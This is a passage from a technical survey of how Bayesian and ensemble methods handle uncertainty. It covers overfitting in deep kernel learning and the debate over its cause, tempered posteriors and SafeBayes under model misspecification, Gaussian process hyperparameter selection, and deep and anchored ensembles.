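The rest is a normal Gaussian process. The weights affect only the covariance, so they have the same status as the noise variance, the signal variance and the length-scales (now one per feature). Each training step has four parts:

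1. Pass the training inputs through the network.
2. Build the covariance matrix C of the targets from the resulting features.
3. Compute the log marginal likelihood and its gradient.
4. Propagate the gradient back through the kernel into the network, and update the weights and the kernel's own hyperparameters together.

A prediction needs one pass through the network, after which the usual Gaussian process formulas give a mean and a variance. *Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson et al., 2015) reported better results than both scalable Gaussian processes and stand-alone networks on a large collection of problems, including one with 2 million examples. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson et al., 2016) extended the method to classification. The extended method maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood and estimates that bound from small random batches of data.

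### Higher marginal likelihood, worse predictions

The original paper held that the marginal likelihood automatically calibrates the model's complexity, with no need for regularisation or cross-validation. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) tested this, starting with a toy problem that has 200 points and a single input. The network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features, for a total of 5,352 weights and biases, or about 27 per data point.

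An ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve through the data. The deep kernel, trained on all the points at once for 10,000 steps, gave a jagged curve that swung wildly outside the range of the data. The same network overfitted less when trained on squared error for as many steps. Training the deep kernel was also unstable, and five runs from different starting weights ended with different marginal likelihoods and very different curves.

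They then trained the deep kernel on five standard regression datasets in two ways, either computing each gradient from the full dataset or estimating it from a minibatch of 32 or 100 random points. The first three columns of figures give the log marginal likelihood per training point (higher is better), and the last three give the NLPD on test data (lower is better, and it can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1).

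| Dataset | Marginal likelihood: plain GP | Deep, full batch | Deep, minibatch | NLPD: plain GP | Deep, full batch | Deep, minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −1.66 | 2.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 67.55 | 1.12 |
| Energy | −0.07 | 3.01 | 1.21 | −0.15 | 2.63 | −1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.14 | 1.41 | 2.62 | −0.33 | −1.33 | −1.73 |
| Power | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Protein | −1.06 | −0.32 | −0.35 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.29 |

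Full-batch training gave a higher marginal likelihood than the plain Gaussian process on all five datasets, but a worse NLPD on four. Many of the marginal likelihoods are lower bounds, so the gaps between columns are approximate, but the pattern is clear. Some of ML-II's failures with a handful of hyperparameters came from optimisers that stopped at poor optima, whereas here the predictions got worse even though the optimiser reached much higher marginal likelihoods.

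On Boston, the full-batch deep kernel does worse than the plain Gaussian process mostly because its error bars are too narrow. With targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its RMSE was 0.41, modestly higher than the Gaussian process's 0.37. If every forecast had the same standard deviation, the deep kernel's NLPD of 67.55 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.035, roughly a twelfth of the typical error.

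Ober and colleagues also conclude that a deep kernel can overfit more than an ordinary network. Measured by NLPD, it did so under full-batch training on Energy, Power and Protein, but not on Kin40K or Boston. On Boston, the ordinary network's NLPD was even worse, at 132.41.

Minibatch training improved the NLPD on all five datasets, even though it reached a lower marginal likelihood on four of them. Ober and colleagues attribute this to the noise in minibatch gradients, which acts as a regulariser. On Boston and Energy, the minibatch version also replaced the exact marginal likelihood with the lower bound, so Power and Protein are cleaner comparisons, though their gains are smaller.

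Another test varied the batch size directly, using a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, to predict age from photographs in the UTKFace dataset. Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 increased the lower bound from 1.03 to 1.43 per point and reduced the RMSE from 0.38 to 0.34. But the NLPD rose from 4.74 to 10.43 because the error bars became much too narrow.

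### The dispute over the explanation

To explain the overfitting, Ober and colleagues factor the signal variance out of the covariance matrix. Write C = σ_f² A, where A holds the correlations between training points plus the noise variance relative to σ_f². The log marginal likelihood is then, up to a constant,

−yᵀA⁻¹y / (2σ_f²) − (N/2) log σ_f² − ½ log |A|

Setting the derivative with respect to σ_f² to zero gives

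σ̂_f² = yᵀA⁻¹y / N

and substituting this into the first term, the data fit, makes it exactly −N/2 for any kernel. With 200 points that is −100, and the data-fit term did settle near −100 on the toy problem.

The other two terms make up the complexity penalty, so at the optimum any difference in marginal likelihood between two kernels must come from that penalty. Ober and colleagues argue that σ_f² cannot fall much without spoiling the fit, so the penalty must fall mainly through |A|, which shrinks as the training points become more correlated. By this account, a kernel with thousands of hyperparameters can correlate all the points, including unrelated ones, and still fit every target. On the toy problem, the learned correlation between a chosen point and every other input was close to 1, and runs with less correlation reached lower marginal likelihoods.

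The four researchers who introduced deep kernel learning answered in 2025. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept the proposition but reject the inference from it, because the optimal σ_f² depends on all the other hyperparameters and on the data. Substituting it into the second term as well gives, up to a constant,

−(N/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y / N) − ½ log |A|

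The quantity yᵀA⁻¹y is large when the kernel's correlations fit the targets badly, so the objective still contains a data-fit term. They add that the 2021 argument would apply to almost any kernel. If shrinking |A| were all that mattered, a squared exponential kernel would always learn a huge length-scale and produce almost straight lines, which does not happen.

For example, with two noise-free points, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.99 lowers ½ log |A| by 1.96, whatever the targets are. If both targets are 1, the optimal σ_f² falls from 1 to 0.5 and the log marginal likelihood rises by 2.65. If the targets are 1 and −1, the optimal σ_f² rises from 1 to 100 and the log marginal likelihood falls by 2.65. The original data-fit term equals −1 in every case, so it does not contribute to either change in the log marginal likelihood.

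The reply is right about the algebra. The 2021 paper kept the log σ_f² term but dismissed it as having little freedom, and the two-point case shows that the term can outweigh the change in |A|. The proposition therefore does not establish that maximising the marginal likelihood drives all the points together.

The experiments are unaffected. The reply reports no new ones and accepts that the marginal likelihood can overfit when the method ignores uncertainty about the hyperparameters. Over-correlation also remains possible under the corrected formula. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022), which Wilson co-wrote, considers the extreme case of optimising the covariance matrix itself without constraints. The solution is the empirical covariance of the data, which for a single set of targets gives every pair of points a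 correlation of 1 or −1. A sufficiently flexible kernel can therefore over-correlate the data while satisfying the data-fit term. It is unclear how far this explains the Boston result, because the direct evidence of over-correlation comes from the toy problem.

The two sides also disagree about how to train deep kernels. Ober and colleagues attribute the success of deep kernels to minibatch noise. According to the reply, full-batch training regularly works well, even with small datasets, and the best procedure depends on the architecture and the application. The reply supports this with a list of successful applications, whereas Ober and colleagues' 2021 experiments varied the batch size and kept the rest of the set-up nearly fixed. Those experiments are good evidence that minibatch noise helped on the datasets tested, but they do not show that deep kernels need it in general.

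Ober's doctoral thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2022), describes one way over-correlation can arise. In "feature collapse", the network squeezes all the training inputs onto a small surface in feature space. A new input that is nothing like the training data can land beside training points, and the Gaussian process gives it narrow error bars. This failure is particularly bad when an optimiser will choose the model's inputs, because the information that an input is unfamiliar is lost before the Gaussian process computes its uncertainty.

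The reply suggests weight decay as a possible remedy, but Ober considers it largely ineffective for deep kernels because the network can shrink its features and the Gaussian process can shrink its length-scales to match. The full-batch models in the table above already used a small weight decay. Ober expects more from methods that constrain the network's layers so that distant inputs stay distant in feature space.

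Joint fitting by ML-II is still in use. *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* (2026) describes it as the way to train a deep kernel for a heart simulator. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) cites the overfitting risk and recommends minibatches and extra regularisation.

### Changing the objective

Lotfi and colleagues proposed a different quantity to maximise. By the chain rule of probability, the log marginal likelihood is a sum of one-step predictions:

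log p(y | θ) = Σ log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), θ)

The first terms of the sum score predictions made from almost no data, but they count as much as the last terms, which are closer to the predictions people want to use. Fong and Holmes prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log marginal likelihood equals leave-p-out cross-validation averaged over every possible p and every held-out set. The conditional marginal likelihood drops the first m − 1 terms of the sum, so it scores the later points given the earlier ones.

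In one example, Lotfi and colleagues fitted 50 points with a kernel that has a shape parameter α, and assumed twice the true noise level. Setting α to 0.001 gave better predictions from 15 points or fewer, while 0.3 was better with 50 or more. The marginal likelihood favoured 0.001 because the early terms dominated its sum. The conditional marginal likelihood followed test performance much more closely.

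They also trained deep kernels on 100 to 700 points with the conditional objective, conditioning on 90 percent of the training data and scoring the rest. This gave lower test error when data were scarce, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew. In a transfer task, estimating the pose of heads the model had not seen, mean squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel and from 0.10 to 0.076 with another, although the reported margins overlap. On handwriting recognition, accuracy rose with two kernels and fell slightly with a third.

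There are reasons to discount these results. Ober notes that Lotfi and colleagues ran only 100 optimisation steps, which in his experience is far too few to reach an optimum, so the comparison may be weak evidence of where either objective would converge. He also objects that m is one more setting to tune. *Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023) gives a simple regression example in which the conditional marginal likelihood favours the model that generalises worse. This can happen when data is limited and the models with better priors are further from the truth.

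More importantly for calibration, Lotfi and colleagues do not expect the conditional version to prevent overfitting. It corrects the tendency to underfit small datasets, but it still selects a single value for each hyperparameter and ignores uncertainty about those values.

### Averaging over the weights

MacKay's argument for fixing a hyperparameter applies only when the data determine it sharply. Two hundred data points cannot sharply determine 5,352 network weights, so marginalising over the hyperparameters should matter a great deal. Ober and colleagues gave each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the weights together with the other hyperparameters. They discarded the first 10,000 samples, then ran 1,000 more iterations and kept every tenth sample.

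The averaged predictions showed none of the earlier overfitting. Outside the range of the data, the error bars were wider than those of the plain Gaussian process. The method also worked on a smaller subset of the points. The evidence is two plots, with no measurements of coverage, but the difference from the single fitted network is large.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs gradients over the whole dataset, which rules it out for large image collections. For those, Ober and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which turns ordinary minibatch training into an approximate sampler by adding noise to each step:

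φ ← φ + (ε/2) G + √ε z

G is a minibatch estimate of the gradient of the log posterior, ε is the step size and z is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. As ε shrinks, the added noise, which scales with √ε, outweighs the minibatch error, which scales with ε, so the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at a peak. SGLD has no acceptance test to correct its errors, so it samples the posterior less accurately than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The deep kernel runs also replaced the marginal likelihood with its lower bound. Each run started from a trained network, discarded the weights from the first 100 passes through the data, and then saved the weights on every other pass for another 100, giving 50 networks to average.

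On UTKFace, averaging cut the deep kernel's RMSE from 0.38 to 0.16 and its NLPD from 4.74 to −0.42. A plain network sampled in the same way had the same RMSE and an NLPD of −0.39, so the Gaussian process on top added little. Freezing the pretrained network and fitting only the Gaussian process by ML-II was nearly as good here as averaging over the weights, and took much less computation. Ober and colleagues got an RMSE of 0.17 and an NLPD of −0.37 this way, using five features instead of ten.

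The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, are less dramatic. All figures below are for a batch size of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | NLPD | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, single fit | 0.79 | 2.05 | 0.18 |
| Network, averaged with SGLD | 0.79 | 1.89 | 0.18 |
| Pretrained deep kernel, all weights fitted by ML-II | 0.79 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Pretrained deep kernel, network frozen | 0.78 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
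| Deep kernel, averaged with SGLD | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.13 |

The averaged deep kernel has the lowest calibration error, at 0.13, but most of its advantage over the plain network comes from the Gaussian process layer. Averaging lowered the deep kernel's error by only 0.02 and left the plain network's unchanged. The frozen version also reached 0.13 when the batch size was 500. Averaging may have helped so little partly because 50 networks sampled from a single run probably cover only a small part of the posterior.

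An ECE of 0.13 is still far from calibration. If all of the error is overconfidence, the model was about 91 percent confident on average and right 78 percent of the time. Adding randomly cropped and flipped copies of the training images reduced the ECE more than averaging did, to 0.09 for the pretrained deep kernel fitted by ML-II. Both figures were also measured on ordinary test images, which no optimiser had selected for a high score.

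## Linear regression with the wrong noise model

Averaging over network weights removed the overfitting in the deep-kernel toy problem, but in other problems the average still overfits. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in ordinary linear regression. The posterior has an exact formula, so a poor sampler or optimiser cannot be causing the overfitting. The models include the correct curve and are wrong only about the noise.

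### The experiment

Each data point has an input S and a target Y, and a fair coin decides how to generate them:

- Heads: draw S uniformly between −1 and 1, and set Y to Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1/20.
- Tails: set both S and Y to exactly 0.

The true curve is Y = 0 everywhere. The candidate models are polynomials in S of degree 0 to 50, all assuming Gaussian noise with the same variance at every input. The prior puts more than half of its probability on degree 0. The analysis uses full Bayesian model averaging, with posterior weights over the degree, the coefficients and the noise variance.

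The best model available is the simplest one, a flat line at zero with a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and 0. Yet as the data accumulate, the posterior shifts towards polynomials of increasingly high degree. After 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), the averaged curve swings well away from zero. It overfits less than plain least squares, but still badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), which lie exactly on the correct curve, and repeated the analysis, the predictions became very good.

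The main measurements used 50 independent Gaussian inputs instead of the powers of S. The target was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise, and about half the points, chosen by coin flip, were again set to exactly zero. The best model now uses four inputs and has an expected squared error of 1/40. Averaged over 30 runs, the squared error of the Bayesian average was about three times that until roughly 100 data points, after which it slowly recovered. With 100 candidate inputs instead of 50, recovery took far more data.

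They also measured reliability, defined as the ratio of the actual squared error to the squared error that the predictive distribution implies. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher ratio means overconfidence. The Bayesian average was badly overconfident over the same range of sample sizes, so its error bars were too narrow to show that the curve was wrong.

### The best wrong model

The pseudo-true distribution is the least wrong model in a class, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that produced the data. It also has the lowest expected log loss on new data.

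In linear regression the pseudo-true distribution has two further merits. For a model with coefficients β and noise variance σ²,

expected log loss = (expected squared error of β) / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

For any σ², the coefficients with the lowest expected squared error minimize the first term. Given those coefficients, the best σ² equals their expected squared error. The pseudo-true model therefore predicts as well as any model in the class, and its predicted average squared error is correct.

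It is still not calibrated at every input. In the polynomial example, its predicted standard deviation is 0.158 everywhere, while the true value is 0 at S = 0 and 0.224 elsewhere. Its 95 percent intervals contain every point at S = 0 but only 83 percent of the others, so overall coverage is 92 percent. If an optimiser chose the inputs and avoided S = 0, coverage would drop to 83 percent. Every model in the class has this fault, so even a posterior concentrated on the best model would have it.

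### Hypercompression

The posterior does not concentrate on the pseudo-true model because a mixture of polynomials can approximate noise that varies with the input, even though each polynomial must have the same noise variance everywhere. Suppose the posterior favours a small noise variance and many different wiggly curves. All the curves pass close to (0, 0), where half the data lie, so the mixture's predictions vary little there. Elsewhere the curves spread apart, which has the same effect as extra noise. The mixture is therefore closer to the truth than any model with a constant noise level.

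An example with invented numbers shows how this can improve the log loss while making everything else worse. Suppose the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of 0.05 at S = 0 and 0.15 elsewhere, and its central prediction is off by 0.2 everywhere except at S = 0.

| | Pseudo-true model | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log loss | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Mean squared error | 0.025 | 0.045 |
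| Squared error implied by its own variance | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Reliability ratio | 1 | 3.6 |

The averaged forecast gains more log score at the easy points than it loses by having the wrong curve everywhere else. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data, and the averaged forecast gives a shorter encoding than the best single model does. The published version of their paper, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), says this happens when the posterior puts its mass on distributions that are much further from the truth than their average is.

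If the model and prior were right, hypercompression would be almost impossible. When the true parameter is drawn from the prior, the probability that the mixture's total log loss is lower than the true parameter's by K nats or more is at most e^(−K). In one run, the mixture's lead exceeded 30 nats after about 90 points, which would have a probability below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. A lead that large is strong evidence that the model is wrong, but in practice nobody knows the pseudo-true model well enough to compute the lead directly.

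The Bayesian average did well on NLPD in this experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that someone who cares only about log loss should use the standard posterior. But a good NLPD can hide a serious failure for anyone who uses the central prediction or the stated error.

A posterior can also put far too much probability on one wrong model. In another of their examples, a fair coin is modelled as landing heads either 20 percent or 80 percent of the time, so both models are equally wrong. But if 100 tosses give 55 heads, the posterior odds are about a million to one in favour of 80 percent. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in more than a third of runs of 100 tosses. Averaging over the two models then amounts to picking one of them more or less at random.

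### Tempering the posterior

The proposed remedy gives the data less weight. A tempered posterior, also known as a power posterior, raises the likelihood to a power η:

p_η(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^η p(θ)

Here θ stands for all the unknowns. Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 gives the prior. With η at 0.5, 100 observations count as much as 50 would. In the polynomial example, an η of about 0.4 restored good predictions.

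Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data:

1. List candidate values, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 0.004.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points only.
3. Draw a model from that posterior, in principle, and record the log loss that this single model would be expected to suffer on the next point.
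4. Add up these losses and choose the η with the smallest total.

The third step matters most because it averages the losses of the individual models. The marginal likelihood also adds up losses on successive points, but it uses the loss of the mixture. If two equally weighted models give the next observation densities of 1 and 0.01, the mixture's density is 0.505 and its loss is 0.68, while the average of the two separate losses is 2.30. A mixture of poor models can't score well under SafeBayes, and the SafeBayes total is close to the marginal likelihood's only when the models with substantial weight agree. A second version of SafeBayes scores the single model at the posterior mean, so it doesn't score the mixture either.

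Both versions did well in the main experiment. They needed about twice as many points to reach a given error as they did with a correct noise model, which is expected when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct noise model, they were only slightly worse than the ordinary posterior.

SafeBayes also has drawbacks. The η it chooses depends on the order of the data, even if that order is arbitrary. The original proof that the method finds the best model requires a bound on how much the candidate densities can differ, which Gaussian regression violates. The proof also applies to an average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final one.

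Tempering also does not help in two cases listed in the *Supplementary material* to the 2017 paper. In the first, the prior puts too little probability near the best model. In the second, the pseudo-true distribution is not the best choice for the task. For example, a model with Gaussian noise estimates the mean, whatever the value of η, but minimising absolute error on skewed data requires the median. Reward models trained on labels that do not reflect what developers want have a similar problem, because every hypothesis in the posterior shares the error.

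### When the regularisation strength is the hyperparameter

The experiment closest to the practice of fixing hyperparameters uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero by penalising their squares. Grünwald and van Ommen kept all 50 inputs in a single model, so there was no averaging over model size. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero and a prior covariance of σ²Σ₀, the mean of the tempered posterior is

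(Σ₀⁻¹ + η XᵀX)⁻¹ η Xᵀy = (λ Σ₀⁻¹ + XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy, with λ = 1/η

where X holds the inputs and y the targets. The right-hand side is the ordinary ridge estimate with penalty λ. As far as the central prediction is concerned, lowering η from 1 to 0.1 is the same as making the prior ten times as precise. Choosing η therefore means choosing a familiar hyperparameter, and Bayesian statistics already has a standard way to do that.

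With the correct noise model, setting λ by ML-II gave the best squared error and reliability of all the methods tried. With half the points at zero, ML-II regularised far too little and performed terribly, while both versions of SafeBayes predicted well even with small samples.

This happens because hypercompression inflates the mixture's log scores on successive points, which add up to the log marginal likelihood. A setting with little regularisation lets the curves vary, and the mixture then scores higher by imitating the noise. Using held-out data does not fix this if the score is still log loss. In further experiments, leave-one-out cross-validation failed badly when it chose η by log loss but worked well with squared error. The choice of score matters in the same way for stacking, which uses held-out predictions to decide how much weight to give each of several models.

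This result does not directly show that hyperparameter marginalisation fails, because ML-II uses one value of λ and Grünwald and van Ommen did not average over its posterior. Averaging would probably help little, though, since the posterior weights each λ by the same marginal likelihood that ML-II maximises, and so favours the same under-regularised settings. MacKay's approximation suggests the posterior would also be fairly narrow. If the data determined 30 of the 50 coefficients well, the standard deviation of log λ would be about √(2/30), or 0.26, and most of the weight would lie within a factor of 1.7 of the peak. This estimate is only a rough guide when the noise model is wrong. The equivalence between λ and 1/η also covers only the coefficients, so the two approaches can estimate the noise variance differently and therefore differ in how overconfident they are.

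The polynomial and 50-input experiments are more direct evidence against averaging. In these, the polynomial degree or the number of inputs acts as a hyperparameter, and the predictions are poor even though the analysis averages over it fully. Replacing the prior on model size with a uniform one made no visible difference.

### How far the result reaches

With a correct noise model, full averaging did very well on squared error, reliability and finding the right number of inputs, and adding 50 more irrelevant inputs did no harm. But in the ridge experiment, SafeBayes beat the ordinary posterior even though the noise model was right. The true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied, and a smaller η partly corrected for that. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the coefficients from the prior itself, the ordinary posterior was at least as good as any other method.

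The failing case is also artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and think an analyst who plotted the data would probably notice the problem. The same failure appeared on a smaller scale when the easy points were scattered closely around zero instead of lying exactly on it. Fixing the noise variance well above its best value prevented the failure, because forecasts at the easy points could no longer become extremely confident. Evidence from real data is mixed. The 2014 paper mentions a test on several datasets, where ordinary Bayes beat a method related to SafeBayes on most, but the 2017 version cites later work in which SafeBayes did substantially better on several others.

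Theory also limits the claim of inconsistency. A theorem by De Blasi and Walker, as Grünwald and van Ommen summarise it, guarantees that the posterior eventually concentrates on the pseudo-true distribution if a finite number of small neighbourhoods can cover the model class. The condition holds with at most 50 or 100 inputs, which agrees with the slow recovery in the experiments, though a guarantee of eventual recovery is little help to someone with 80 data points. The condition fails with infinitely many inputs. The "inconsistency" in the title refers to this infinite case, in which the posterior might never recover. The experiments suggest this but don't prove it.

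A more general challenge to tempering comes from McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. They prove that once the posterior has concentrated, the choice of η hardly affects predictions. Take a Gaussian with unknown mean, a noise variance assumed to be 1 and a flat prior on the mean. The predictive variance is

1 + 1/(ηn)

With 10 observations, lowering η from 1 to 0.4 raises the predictive variance from 1.1 to 1.25. With 1,000 observations, the increase is negligible, from 1.001 to 1.0025. If the true noise variance is 4, all of these values are far too low. McLatchie and colleagues therefore conclude that tempering does not cure miscalibration due to misspecification. It changes how widely the posterior spreads around the pseudo-true model, which is itself miscalibrated.

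The two sets of results are compatible. The theorem assumes that the posterior concentrates, and the problem in the coin-toss experiments arises because it has not yet done so. McLatchie and colleagues also find that η can matter in small samples, in one example even with 100 observations. Tempering may therefore help a posterior reach the best available model sooner, but it cannot make that model's error bars right at each input. McLatchie and colleagues add that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions, so the theorem does not show that tempering is harmless or useless for those networks. Work on setting the power from data continues, for example in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026).

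### Gaussian processes with the wrong correlation function

A Gaussian process can be wrong in a similar way if its kernel assumes a function that is too smooth or too rough. *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2013) studied this for noise-free data. It starts with the simplest case, where the correlation function is fixed, possibly wrongly, and only the overall variance σ² is estimated. This variance scales the error bars but doesn't affect the central prediction.

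As with deep kernels, maximum likelihood gives σ² = yᵀR⁻¹y / n, where R is now the assumed correlation matrix of the n training points. The cross-validation estimate, a basic form of recalibration on held-out data, leaves out each point in turn, predicts it from the rest, divides the squared error by the variance predicted with σ² = 1, and averages the results. If the correlation function is right, both estimates are correct on average and maximum likelihood is more precise. If the correlation function is wrong, both are biased at new inputs, and in Bachoc's simulations more data did not remove the bias. With irregularly spaced training points, cross-validation usually had the smaller bias.

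He then used two standard test functions, Ishigami with three inputs and Morris with ten, and averaged the results over 100 training sets of 100 points each. The last two columns give the absolute log ratio of actual to predicted squared error. Zero is ideal, and 0.69 means the predicted variance is too large or too small by a factor of two.

| Function | Kernel | Length-scales | Maximum likelihood | Cross-validation |
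|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami | Exponential | Fixed at 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ishigami | Squared exponential | Fixed at 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Ishigami | Squared exponential | Fixed at good values | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Morris | Exponential | Ten, fitted | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Morris | Squared exponential | Ten, fitted | 0.79 | 1.56 |

Cross-validation did better when the kernel was unsuitable, either because the exponential kernel assumes a much rougher function than the true one or because the length-scale was poor. In the second row, maximum likelihood misestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 1.4 for cross-validation. With good fixed length-scales, the two methods did equally well. In the last row, the kernel suits the smooth function, but ten length-scales must be fitted from 100 points, and cross-validation did much worse. Cross-validation is therefore not a general replacement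 for the marginal likelihood.

Cross-validation also failed when the training points formed a regular grid. Leaving out one grid point tests predictions only at grid points, and when the correlation function was wrong, the variance estimated this way was inaccurate between them. Inputs chosen by an optimiser present the same difficulty on a larger scale.

Averaging over σ² would not have corrected the maximum likelihood forecast. With a flat prior on log σ², integrating out σ² turns the Gaussian forecast into a Student t distribution with n degrees of freedom. For 100 points, this widens the 95 percent intervals by only about 1 percent, while the standard deviation in the second row of the table is off by roughly 60 percent. Averaging has little effect because the data determine σ² precisely, but that value is wrong for predictions at new inputs.

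How bad can this get as data accumulate? Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, derive a limit for the case in which the data are noise-free and only the scale σ is fitted. Suppose the true function is smoother than typical draws from the Gaussian process, in the precise sense that it has a finite norm in the function space that belongs to the kernel. The argument then has three steps:

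1. The quantity yᵀR⁻¹y never exceeds the square of that norm, however many points there are. The fitted σ therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
2. The prediction error at any input is at most the norm times the standard deviation that the model would report with σ = 1.
3. Dividing the error by the standard deviation actually reported gives a ratio that grows no faster than √n.

Karvonen and colleagues call this slow overconfidence. Going from 100 to 10,000 points raises the upper limit on the ratio tenfold, but their numerical tests suggest that the actual ratio is usually smaller. For some very smooth functions, the error bars are even too wide. If the function is rougher than the kernel assumes, the fitted scale grows and widens the error bars, which offsets part of the mistake. Overconfidence can grow considerably faster when σ is held fixed, so fitting even one hyperparameter partly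 protects against a wrong smoothness assumption.

The guarantee does not extend to the case where the length-scale is also fitted, for which Hadji and Szabó found that coverage can tend to zero. Pion and Vazquez also cite Petit and colleagues' comparison of ways to select hyperparameters, in which the choice of model family often mattered more than the choice of criterion. Bachoc's results for the Ishigami function are consistent with this. With the length-scales held at values chosen for accuracy, switching from the exponential to the squared exponential kernel cut the mean squared error from 1.70 to 1.32, and roughly halved the variance error under maximum likelihood, from 0.54 to 0.28.

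## Ensembles of networks trained by gradient descent

In the earlier cases, a prior and a likelihood determined each hypothesis's weight. Training a network several times by gradient descent also produces hypotheses to average, but the optimiser determines which ones, and nobody computes their posterior probabilities. It is not obvious what posterior, if any, the set represents.

### Networks that differ only in their seeds

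The usual method, the deep ensemble, trains M networks on the same data with the same hyperparameters. Only the random seed differs. For classification, the prediction is the plain average:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, w_m)

For regression, each network typically predicts a mean and a noise variance. The average of the variances estimates the noise, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

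Deep ensembles are still the standard baseline. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that they were more accurate and better calibrated than approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, though the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. However, *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2025) describes an ensemble's variance as a practical heuristic with no rigorous probabilistic foundation.

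Linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights shows why. It has a single optimum, so every seed ends at the same weights and the ensemble has no spread, whether there are ten data points or ten million, even though the posterior variance would be very different in the two cases. A neural network has many optima, so different seeds give different functions. These functions tend to disagree more away from the training data, where the loss does not constrain them, but nothing makes the size of the disagreement match a posterior variance.

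### Anchoring each network to a draw from the prior

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, change the training loss to make the spread approximate a posterior. Ordinary weight decay pulls every network towards zero. In an anchored ensemble, each network has its own anchor, a random draw from the prior over the weights, and the penalty pulls the network towards that anchor. For regression with noise variance σ², network j minimises

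Loss_j = (1/N) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i; w_j))² + (1/N) Σ_k (σ² / s_k²) (w_jk − a_jk)²

where s_k² is the prior variance of weight k and a_jk is its anchor in network j. If the data say nothing about a weight, it stays at its anchor, and so varies across the ensemble as much as it does under the prior. If the data determine the weight completely, all the networks agree on it.

Between these extremes, the ensemble varies less than the posterior. Pearce and colleagues analyse the case where the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian in the weights. If a single weight has prior variance 1 and the data amount to one measurement of it with variance 1/9, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, which is a standard deviation of about 0.32. Training moves the weight to 0.9 times the measurement plus 0.1 times the anchor. Since the anchors have variance 1, the trained weights have variance 0.01 and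 a standard deviation of only 0.1.

Drawing the anchors with a variance of 10 would correct this. In general, the ensemble recovers the posterior if the anchors have covariance

Σ_anchor = Σ_prior + Σ_prior Σ_like⁻¹ Σ_prior

where Σ_like is the covariance of the likelihood as a function of the weights. Nobody knows Σ_like for a large network, so Pearce and colleagues draw the anchors from the prior. The trained weights then have the right mean, but their covariance is

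Σ_ensemble = Σ_post Σ_prior⁻¹ Σ_post

If the weights are rescaled so that the prior covariance is the identity, the anchored ensemble's covariance is the square of the posterior covariance. Each eigenvalue of the posterior covariance is then the share of the prior variance that remains along one direction. Anchoring squares this share, so 0.5 becomes 0.25, while 0 and 1 stay the same. Under the Gaussian assumptions, the ensemble therefore recovers the posterior if and only if the data determine each direction either completely or not at all.

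Pearce and colleagues argue that real networks partly meet this condition. If a hidden unit is inactive on every training input, the weight on its output affects predictions elsewhere but not the fit. Two weights may also be perfectly correlated, so that the data determine their sum but not their difference. Wider networks should have more of these inactive units and correlated weights. On the Boston housing data, they compared anchored ensembles with a Gaussian process that represents an infinitely wide network. The predictions became more similar as the networks became wider and the ensembles larger, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

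On ten regression datasets, anchored ensembles of five to ten networks did best where there was little noise. Their NLPD on Yacht was 0.37, against a published 1.18 for deep ensembles, and on Energy it was 0.96 against 1.38. They did slightly worse than deep ensembles on noisy data, for example 2.89 against 2.83 on Protein. The deep ensembles also modelled noise that varied with the input, so anchoring was not the only difference between the methods.

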